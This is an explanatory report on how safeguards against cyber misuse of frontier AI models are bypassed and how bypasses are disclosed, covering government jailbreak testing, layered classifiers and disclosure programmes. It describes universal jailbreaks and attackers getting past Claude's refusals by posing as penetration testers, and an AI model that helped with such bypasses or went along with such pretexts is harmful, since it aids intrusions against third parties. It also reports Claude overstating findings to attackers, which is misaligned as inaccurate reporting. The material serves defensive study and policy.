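# How safeguards against cyber misuse of frontier AI models are bypassed, and how outsiders report and disclose the bypasses

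## AI models that can hack, their safeguards, and how software flaws are disclosed

Developers of the most capable AI models add safeguards to keep people from using the models for cyberattacks. Researchers and attackers look for ways to bypass these safeguards. A researcher who finds one has to decide whom to tell, how much to publish and when. The AI industry has no settled practice for these decisions.

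*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Claude Fable 5 is the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards, intended for general use. Anthropic released both on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government put them under export controls after learning of a report that described a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

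Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They do many kinds of work, such as drafting text, answering questions and writing programs. A model that reads and writes code well can also check code for mistakes. Some mistakes are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone break a security rule the software should uphold. For example, a web shop has a vulnerability if it shows one customer another customer's invoices. A person or model can find a vulnerability by reading the code, or by feeding the program odd inputs and watching what happens. Exploiting the vulnerability means building an input or program that uses it to steal data, take control or cause damage, which can take far more work than finding it.

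Defenders need both skills. A company has to find the flaws in its software before it can repair them, and many companies hire penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Security people call such skills dual use, because a penetration tester and a criminal may type the same commands. Anthropic says in a July 2026 post on Fable 5's safeguards that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, which a model usually cannot check from the text it is given.

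Repairs can also help attackers, because a patch shows where the flaw was. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026) in the news site The Record. It also counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers say AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, but one analyst called it only "possible" that attackers use models to compare patched and unpatched versions of a program to work out an attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI-driven discovery exposes old flaws, according to Computer Weekly.

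### Safeguards and bypasses

A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use of a model. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They can run a classifier alongside it, which is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. They can also limit who gets access and search records of past use for signs of abuse. Anthropic uses all of these for Fable 5.

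Because a classifier will sometimes misjudge a request, Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This deliberate over-blocking is called the safety margin, and it inconveniences honest users. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) reports that a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks set off the classifier, and the conversation was switched to an older model.

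A bypass is any way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is a bypass that works through what the user writes to the model. Anthropic treats the two words as synonyms, but "bypass" is useful as the broader term because some bypasses don't depend on what the user writes. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes an NCSC post that lists jailbreaking alongside indirect prompt injection, in which the model encounters the instructions in a web page or document it reads during a task.

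Jailbreaks differ in how many blocked tasks they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little more than one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked tasks with a single technique, so an attacker can move from one stage of an attack to the next without finding another jailbreak. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests within the safety margin that were probably harmless anyway.

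Developers would rather hear about all of these from people trying to help them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. Red-teaming safeguards means making authorised attempts to defeat them in order to improve them.

Bengio and colleagues also distinguish malicious use, where a person sets out to cause harm with an AI system, from malfunction, where the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. A bypass enables malicious use, since the model does what its user asks while the user works against the developer. A model that broke into a computer nobody had asked it to touch would be a different problem, which screening users would do little to prevent and which this report does not cover.

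### How a software flaw becomes public

Software security has a long-standing process for reporting flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the software (the vendor), the vendor gets time to write a fix, and then the parties publish. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the purpose as reducing the attacker's advantage while a fix is under way. Publishing at once would tell attackers about a flaw that users cannot yet repair. Keeping the flaw secret leaves users exposed without their knowing it and gives the vendor less reason to hurry.

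CERT/CC, the Computer Emergency Response Team Coordination Center, is part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It has received reports of software flaws and coordinated fixes between vendors since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). Many people who find flaws deal directly with the vendor and never need a coordinator. A coordinator is useful when the vendor does not answer, when the finder and vendor fall out, or when the flaw affects many vendors at once.

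In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The rule still stands, with exceptions. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that a shorter deadline would not realistically help, because 45 days is already tough for a large organisation. It also argues against a longer one, because researchers who see no prospect of responsible publication tend to go public on their own to pressure the vendor into acting.

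A flaw in ParcelBox, an imaginary file-transfer server, shows how the steps fit together. The dates follow the process that CERT/CC sets out for cases it coordinates.

- **Monday, March 2, 2026.** A researcher notices that ParcelBox will hand stored files to a visitor who has not logged in, if the request has a certain malformed address. The researcher writes to the vendor and hears nothing.
- **Friday, March 6.** The researcher reports the flaw to CERT/CC, which checks that it is real and agrees to help. It could have declined, for instance because the flaw was minor or its staff were busy.
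- **Monday, March 9.** CERT/CC contacts the vendor. The embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, runs for 45 days from this attempt, to April 23.
- **Wednesday, March 18.** The vendor replies. Its engineers trace the flaw to one missing check in the code that reads addresses, and start on a patch.
- **Wednesday, April 8.** The patch passes its tests. A second company, which builds ParcelBox into its own product, receives it privately.
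- **Monday, April 13.** CERT/CC sends a draft advisory to the researcher and both companies for comment. The draft carries a CVE number, an identifier from a shared public catalogue, so that everyone can be sure they mean the same flaw.
- **Thursday, April 23.** The vendor releases the patch, and CERT/CC, the vendor and the researcher publish their advisories. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then adds an entry, and customers install the patch.

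If the vendor had never replied, CERT/CC would have sent a reminder and published anyway. It would probably have published sooner if attackers had started using the flaw in late March, and it would have given the vendor more time if the flaw had required a change to a technical standard. Embargoes also fail by accident. CERT/CC warns that every extra party and every extra week makes a leak more likely, and that someone else can find the same flaw. After April 23, customers who are slow to install the patch are easier to attack, because attackers read advisories too.

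Customers with hundreds of patches waiting usually judge which matter most by the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the non-profit organisation FIRST maintains. It turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a score from 0 to 10. Sophos, a security company, lists some of the questions: whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to do something, and how badly the flaw damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Anyone on the network can attack ParcelBox without an account or a victim's help, and can read everything on it but not change anything. Under CVSS 3.1, those answers give a score of 7.5, which is rated high. If the attacker could also alter files and shut the server down, the score would be 9.8, which is rated critical.

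A CVSS score describes a flaw but leaves out much of its context. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". When a vendor withholds the details of a flaw, NVD assumes the worst and may give it the maximum score of 10. Resilient Cyber complains that organisations have for years set repair deadlines by the score, although it doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. It reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has now stopped basing federal deadlines on the score.

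Still, coordinated disclosure is now common, and in some places mandatory. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt the coordinated process. It also cites research finding that disclosure greatly speeds up patches.

### Where a jailbreak differs from a software bug

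The ParcelBox engineers could identify the missing check and close the hole to every attacker by adding it. A model seldom has a single line to fix. Its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from logic written by a programmer, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that flaws in such models are harder to identify precisely. Longpre and colleagues add that a model has no distinct exploited and non-exploited states. Developers usually respond by training the model further or training a classifier, which fixes the flaw only to a degree. After the June report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often, whereas the ParcelBox patch doesn't affect honest users.

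A fix for one wording may also miss the next. Resilient Cyber points out that natural language has endless ways to ask for the same thing, while the rules that filter requests are finite. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, proved in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The NCSC had taken a similar practical view in December 2025, calling prompt injection a residual risk that no product can fully remove.

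Fixing jailbreaks is still useful because the proof does not establish how much skill and time the next successful prompt will take, and a developer can increase both a great deal, though how much is disputed. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work with outside testers, disagree. They write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If they are right, privately reporting a jailbreak improves safety nearly as much as privately reporting a software flaw.

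Checking the fix is harder, though. Most people use these models over the internet, on the developer's computers, and the developer can change a model or its classifiers without any version number that users can see. Longpre and colleagues point out that a finder may then be unable to reproduce the problem or show later that it existed. But when the developer runs the model, a fix reaches every user at once, whereas ParcelBox customers can be left with unpatched copies. Open-weight models don't have this advantage, because anyone can download and keep them.

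A technique that works on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which jailbreak prompts built against openly available models also succeeded against closed ones. But transfer is far from certain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested the same families of jailbreaks on several providers' systems and found that some resisted them while others had numerous weaknesses. When many software products share a flawed component, a coordinator can work out which products contain it, but a jailbreak has to be tried on each model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs", and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a body like CERT/CC to handle them. Longpre and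 colleagues observe that, for now, the finder has to notify each affected company separately.

Finally, the harm from a jailbreak depends on what the model can do without its safeguards, whereas the ParcelBox flaw exposes the same files whoever finds it. Jailbreaking a model that can only repeat a textbook gives an attacker nothing new, but the same technique could be dangerous on a stronger model. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks therefore measures how much a jailbroken model adds to the tools attackers already have. Its example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell just before then would have given attackers a serious advantage, assuming no other tool could find it. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner already detects it. The harm also depends on what the model is connected to.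 Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model with free access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

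## How bypasses became something to report, 2023 to 2025

In 2023 a jailbreak was of little use to a hacker, because the models were poor at hacking. The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) that year, and the institute began testing frontier models in November. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the first two years of testing. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of cyber tasks suited to an apprentice with less than a year's experience. Two years later the best models completed half of them, and one had completed tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience.

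Shayne Longpre, a doctoral candidate at MIT, said in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws* that some jailbreakers shared their methods on social media, and called the situation "a little bit of the Wild West". Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, write that many other researchers reported nothing, or told only one company about a flaw that affected several. They attribute this to a lack of legal protection and confusion about what to report, when and to whom.

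### The first government tests, May 2024

The institute published its first safeguard results on May 20, 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*. It had tested five language models already in public use, which it identified only by colour. It published safeguard results for four of them (Red, Purple, Green and Blue).

The testers first put openly harmful questions to each model and counted how often it complied. Some of the questions came from HarmBench, a public test set. The rest were private and asked for harmful information that people seldom need for legitimate purposes. The testers then built one attack for each model. They tuned the attack on a small set of questions and measured it on a separate set, so a high score meant that the attack worked beyond the questions it was tuned on. They sent everything through the standard programming interface. An automated grader judged the answers,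 and human experts also graded some of them.

An attack can also make a model's answers less accurate, which makes the jailbroken model less dangerous. To check for this, the testers asked harmless questions on similar subjects with and without the attack, and found no substantial drop in accuracy. This is indirect evidence about the harmful answers, for which the institute had no answer key it could report.

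Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking* reports that the models complied with 8% to 28% of the private questions without an attack. With the attack, they complied with 56% to 100% on a single attempt and with nearly all of them when the testers had five attempts. If every attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed about 98% of the time. Attackers can usually retry unless the developer notices them and closes the account, so the five-attempt figure is probably closer to what an attacker would experience.

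UK AISI described its attacks as relatively basic, so the results showed that little effort was enough to bypass the safeguards, but not how much a better-defended model might require. A successful jailbreak also gave a hacker little help, because the models had limited hacking ability. The most capable ones solved more than half of 83 security puzzles written for high-school students, but on 12 puzzles for university students they made progress with only one type of problem. The safeguard tests used single questions, whereas an intrusion takes a long series of steps. The institute said it would study longer tasks next.

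Each developer received the detailed findings on its own model. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the institute declined to say publicly which models were which. Customers therefore could not find out whether a particular product was among the weak ones, or whether its developer had since improved it. Three days before the results appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, had questioned how effective the government's testing was and criticised its dependence on companies' cooperation. The government testers themselves said their work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

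### Ten minutes and seven hours

By December 2025 UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It does not say how many of them it tested for safeguards, but it had found a universal jailbreak for every one it tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered forbidden requests nearly as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Because its experts always succeeded eventually, UK AISI now compared systems by how long the experts took to break their safeguards.

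The trends report compares the safeguards of two unnamed systems released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. An expert defeated the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. Defeating the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, a 40-fold increase, and required the expert to develop a new universal jailbreak. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

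The figure comes from two systems, so it does not give a rate at which safeguards in general improve. It also compares looking up an attack with inventing one, and the 10 minutes partly depended on what was already online. Still, seven hours of a specialist's work is a real obstacle, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer.

Progress outside biology was much more limited. UK AISI often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other kinds of misuse, and some recent systems could still be jailbroken with basic, widely available techniques. Developers sometimes build a monitoring model for only one category of request, which leaves the others exposed. UK AISI adds that a category with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without hindering honest users. Hacking has many harmless uses, so by this reasoning cyber safeguards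 are harder to build than biological ones.

General capability had little to do with how well models resisted attacks, accounting for only about 10% of the variation in data from a public attack competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan. The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort developers spend on building and testing them. It does not expect that effort to prevent all misuse, because the cost of developing a model with any given ability falls quickly and someone will eventually offer that ability without safeguards. But good safeguards on the leading models delay that point and give defenders time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

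Some developers were already letting government testers look for weaknesses. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, which was meant to inform governments about the risks and to help the companies. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the British testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers.

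The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session and impersonate the user. The attack combined ordinary software flaws with hijacking the agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

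These arrangements depended on unusual access. For the biological tests, OpenAI gave the British team versions of its models that don't refuse requests, and let the team read the reasoning of the system that monitors for harmful use. An independent researcher who comes across a jailbreak lacks this access and often has no contact at the company.

### Attacks carried out with Claude

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic published two detailed accounts of attackers using its models. In both, the attackers used Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs for the user.

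Anthropic published the first account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), in August. A criminal had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. According to Anthropic's fuller *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks took place within about a month, and the demands mostly ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

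Claude did much of the work for one attacker that would otherwise have taken a criminal team. It looked for ways into the victims' networks, collected passwords and helped decide which data to take. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much they could pay, and wrote the ransom notes. In the same report, Anthropic describes a person who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently could not have written its core parts without Claude.

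The second account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), followed in November. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group that it believes with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation while banning accounts and notifying victims and authorities.

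Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, citing the volume, speed and pattern of the requests. The human operators still chose the targets, decided what to steal, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per intrusion, such as whether to go from scouting a network to breaking in. In one example from Anthropic's full report on the campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

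Claude also overstated its findings, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so the operators had to spend time checking its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its announcement first gave the peak speed as thousands of requests per second, which the company corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

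In both cases the operators got past Claude's refusals by passing their work off as legitimate security testing. This weakness is hard to fix because real penetration testers make similar requests. Anthropic responded mainly by improving detection. It banned the accounts, worked on classifiers for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners or authorities. The two cases are strong evidence that bypasses lead to real harm, but they give less support to the idea that a reporting programme would have prevented it. A researcher who reported that people could get past Claude's refusals by claiming to be testers would probably have told Anthropic little it didn't know.

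### Protecting the finder

The first proposals for a reporting system addressed the legal risk to researchers who find bypasses. A company's terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a researcher looking for jailbreaks can easily do either. In 2023 the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, asked governments to "clarify and extend legal protections for independent AI red teaming".

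*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) made a similar request to the companies, which could act without waiting for a new law. It asked them to give people who test in good faith a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue them, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend their accounts for the testing. Researchers need both, because either a lawsuit or a suspended account can end the research. Some companies already let outsiders apply to test models before release, and some paid for the computing. The paper described these schemes as welcome first steps, but they left the company in control of who took part.

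Attackers might claim the protection too. Both of the operators that Anthropic caught in 2025 were already pretending to be security testers. This is of some concern if the protection covers account bans, because a company that has to investigate before it closes an account gives an attacker more time. It is less of a concern for a conditional promise not to take legal action. In March 2025, Longpre and Appel proposed that a company make this promise where there is no evidence that the researcher broke its published rules for testing. Such rules can allow attempts to jailbreak the model and forbid attacks on other people's computers, which would have excluded both operations.

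### A report form and a coordination centre

The March 2025 proposal covered much more than legal protection. Its 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC, but their participation did not commit their employers to anything. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* explains that companies had relied on their own staff and pre-approved contractors, who missed too much, and that many flaws are discovered only once millions of people are using a model.

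The group used the word "flaws" because it wanted to cover more than security, so jailbreaks were one kind of flaw among many. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous mental health advice has no vulnerability in the security sense, but people should still be able to report it.

Finders would fill in a standard form, which Longpre and Appel say should include the system and the time, a description of the flaw, how to reproduce it, which of the company's policies it violates, and tags that help the company decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in the model's answers, they also recommend stating how often the bad answer appears. A model can respond to the same prompt differently each time. If it gives the forbidden answer once in 20 tries, an engineer who tries the prompt twice will probably see nothing wrong and may close the report.

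Longpre and Appel wanted developers to set up a proper reporting channel. Many offered only an email address, which makes it hard for a finder to stay anonymous while helping to reproduce the problem, and hard for the company to sort reports. They also wanted companies to pay for a wider range of findings, since bug bounties that included AI were often restricted to security flaws.

The most ambitious part was a new body, the AI Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone who might need to act, including the model's developer and the companies that host it or build products on it. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. The centre would set the delay for sensitive flaws and help settle requests to extend it. This coordination addresses jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, where publication after one company's fix can expose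 the others. But a central store of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, as CERT/CC warns about software flaws.

### The British agencies' advice to developers

In September 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute addressed the same question from the developer's side in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security, a British trade publication, reports that they drew on the NCSC's existing advice on software vulnerabilities and the institute's experience judging a red-teaming competition. The post describes two kinds of scheme: "safeguard bypass disclosure programmes", which take reports, and "safeguard bypass bounty programmes", which also reward them. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched bounty programmes.

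Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of the institute argued for programmes to disclose safeguard bypasses. They said such programmes could help keep safeguards effective after a model's release, when new bypass techniques keep appearing. The programmes could also encourage researchers to disclose responsibly and give them a chance to practise.

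The advice was that developers should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They should review their own safeguards and address the first weaknesses before inviting outsiders, so that they don't pay for findings their own staff could have made. They should also make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance by giving each one a unique identifier.

Kate S and Kirk were open about the limits. Sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and a developer without good basic security might mishandle them. Having a programme does not in itself make a model safer. They also left several large questions for further research, as Infosecurity Magazine reports:

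- how to fix a weakness once someone has found it
- what would motivate people to take part
- how companies could work together on attacks that transfer between models
- how to judge severity without knowing where a model is in use
- how public a programme should be.

The agencies' advice and the March proposal partly conflict on scope. A clearly defined programme is easier to run, and participants know what it will reward. But the narrower it is, the more findings fall outside it, and the people who make those findings are no better off than before. For cyber bypasses, a narrow programme can still work well if it covers techniques that unlock hacking tasks as well as flaws in the company's software.

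Few vendors had gone even that far. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which also appeared in September, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies. It found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. Most of these companies don't build frontier models, so the findings are weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular. They do show that the main obstacle to the proposals was inaction. Google's argument that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix is one of the few reasoned objections a large developer has given.

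The coordination centre has been slow to develop. In July 2026, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released FLARE-AI, an open-source system meant to send a single report to everyone affected (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). It was still a demonstration, and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them.

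## The layered cyber safeguards of 2026 and where each layer fails

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, for defensive use. Anthropic explains in the June system card for its next models (a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards) that Mythos Preview showed a sudden jump in the ability to find and exploit software flaws on its own. Nine weeks after releasing Mythos Preview, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model at least as good at hacking, on general sale. Anthropic had until then kept these abilities from attackers by choosing its customers, but with Fable 5 it had to rely on safeguards that would hold against anyone with an account.

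One of Anthropic's tests shows the size of the jump. The company gave each model a set of crashes in an older version of Firefox and asked for an exploit that could copy a secret file. Claude Opus 4.8, until then its most capable model on general sale, succeeded in 8.8% of attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8%, and Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, in 88.4%. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so these are not success rates against real users. But they show that an attacker would gain far more by getting past Fable 5's safeguards than Opus 4.8's. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch.

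No single safeguard is reliable enough to prevent cyber misuse, so developers layer several. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes this layering as general practice and lists the limits of each type of safeguard.

### One request, layer by layer

If someone with an ordinary Fable 5 account asks for a working exploit for the flaw in ParcelBox, the imaginary file-transfer server, the model will probably decline because it has gone through refusal training. In this training, developers show the model examples of good answers, including refusals, and then reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this changes the model's behaviour but not its abilities. A user who finds a framing that the training did not cover may therefore still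 get the exploit.

Refusal training seems to have improved less than the layers around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted jailbreaks about as well as its recent predecessors when it had no other safeguards. Yet Sol's full set of cyber safeguards blocks roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than earlier sets did.

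Layering affects what counts as a bypass, because prompts that stop the model from refusing defeat one layer while the classifiers keep running. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with prompts. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic rejected the claim and pointed to its classifiers.

Fable 5's classifiers work in two stages. First, a probe, which is a very small classifier, screens all traffic using the model's activations (the numbers inside the model as it works) instead of the text. The probe passes whatever it flags to a separate language model that Anthropic has trained to recognise harmful cyber requests, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the exchange. Running this larger classifier on every request would be slow and expensive, whereas the probe costs very little to run.

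To train these classifiers, Anthropic collected examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks generated by its own automated red-teaming systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools and acts on its own, because those would allow large-scale misuse.

If the system blocks the ParcelBox request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Honest users still get an answer, and the fallback limits what an attacker can get. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, but nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those tests. Opus 4.8 has its own, weaker cyber safeguards. An attacker who sees the notice also knows that the attempt failed and can try something else.

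A penetration tester working for ParcelBox's vendor may need the same exploit for an honest purpose, and identity-based access exists for such people. In June, Anthropic directed them to its Cyber Verification Program, which let approved users do dual-use work with Opus 4.8. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 for partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. By September, it was recommending the newer Opus 5 to verified users and planned to offer them Mythos 5.1 soon, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

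The last layer works after the fact. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, the tier that includes Fable 5, for 30 days. It can then search the records for attacks that no single exchange would reveal. Anthropic says nothing changed for consumers, whose data it already kept. The rule affected businesses with "zero data retention", an arrangement under which the developer does not store their requests or the model's answers. It applies wherever the models are offered, so these businesses could not avoid it by using another company's cloud.

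The businesses objected. Less than three months after the launch, Anthropic reversed the policy for them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The article adds that OpenAI had recently announced its own way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts. Under Anthropic's new scheme, a business can keep the records in its own cloud account, hold the encryption keys and choose a fully automated review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the business pays its cloud provider for the storage. Until the scheme reached them, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, which presumably left the reviewers less to search. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After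 Customer Pushback* notes that the June rule still applies to subscribers outside enterprise plans.

### Which requests Fable 5 should block

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories, according to how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

| Category | Two examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system | Block all |
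| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing an exploit | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging; investigating a break-in from the logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

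The ParcelBox exploit is high-risk dual use, so Fable 5 should block it even for the honest penetration tester. The prohibited category also includes some honest work. For example, defenders regularly practise evading detection software, but Anthropic prohibits this because it has so much potential for harm and is common in real attacks.

Finding vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Anthropic considers a search low-risk, and would like to allow it, if other widely available models could find the same flaw, but high-risk if only Fable 5 could. This boundary moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. It is also hard to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone finds it.

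In September Anthropic adopted a simpler rule. Fable 5.1 will look for flaws in source code for any user, but not in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship commercial software. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary. But the rule also blocks honest researchers who study binaries, and it lets attackers search for flaws in open-source programs, whose source code anyone can download.

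### How OpenAI's design differs

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026: Sol, the cheaper Terra and the smallest, Luna. It rated all three High for cyber risk, one level below Critical, the top of its scale. On all three, a fast classifier picks out messages related to hacking or biology. A second model, the "safety reasoner", then works out where the response falls in a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which resemble Anthropic's probe. If one fires while the model is writing, the system pauses the output until a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Users can choose to retry a blocked request on a weaker model, whereas Fable 5 switches automatically.

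Anthropic draws the line mostly by type of task, while OpenAI puts more weight on scale and autonomy. An ordinary GPT-5.6 user can get help with a human-led search for vulnerabilities, but should not be able to have the model search on its own for a long period or chain exploits against other people's live systems.

OpenAI reasons that a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needs its own jailbreak, the attack takes far more effort and the model's work gets worse. The company therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about narrow ones. It also argues that wide access currently helps defenders more than attackers, because GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. It warns that this advantage might shrink as models improve.

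The next model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came less than two months later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the Critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber work to a group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later. Fortune (2026) put the number of partners at "only a handful". This moved OpenAI closer to Anthropic's arrangement, in which everyone can buy the model but only vetted users get its full hacking ability.

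OpenAI's programme for vetted users, Trusted Access for Cyber, has been open to individuals who verify their identity and to organisations that apply for their teams. Members can get more help with tasks such as confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking patches, in environments where they have permission to work. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk requests.

OpenAI also reports that its real-time checks caught 80.6% of high-risk cyber material in a test set of difficult examples, compared with 94.8% for biology. The set includes borderline cases, so the checks probably catch more of the plainly harmful requests. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught essentially everything in its own test set. The two companies' results aren't comparable, because each company wrote its own test. A classifier can also catch everything if it is strict enough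 to block many harmless requests.

### The safety margin as a decision threshold

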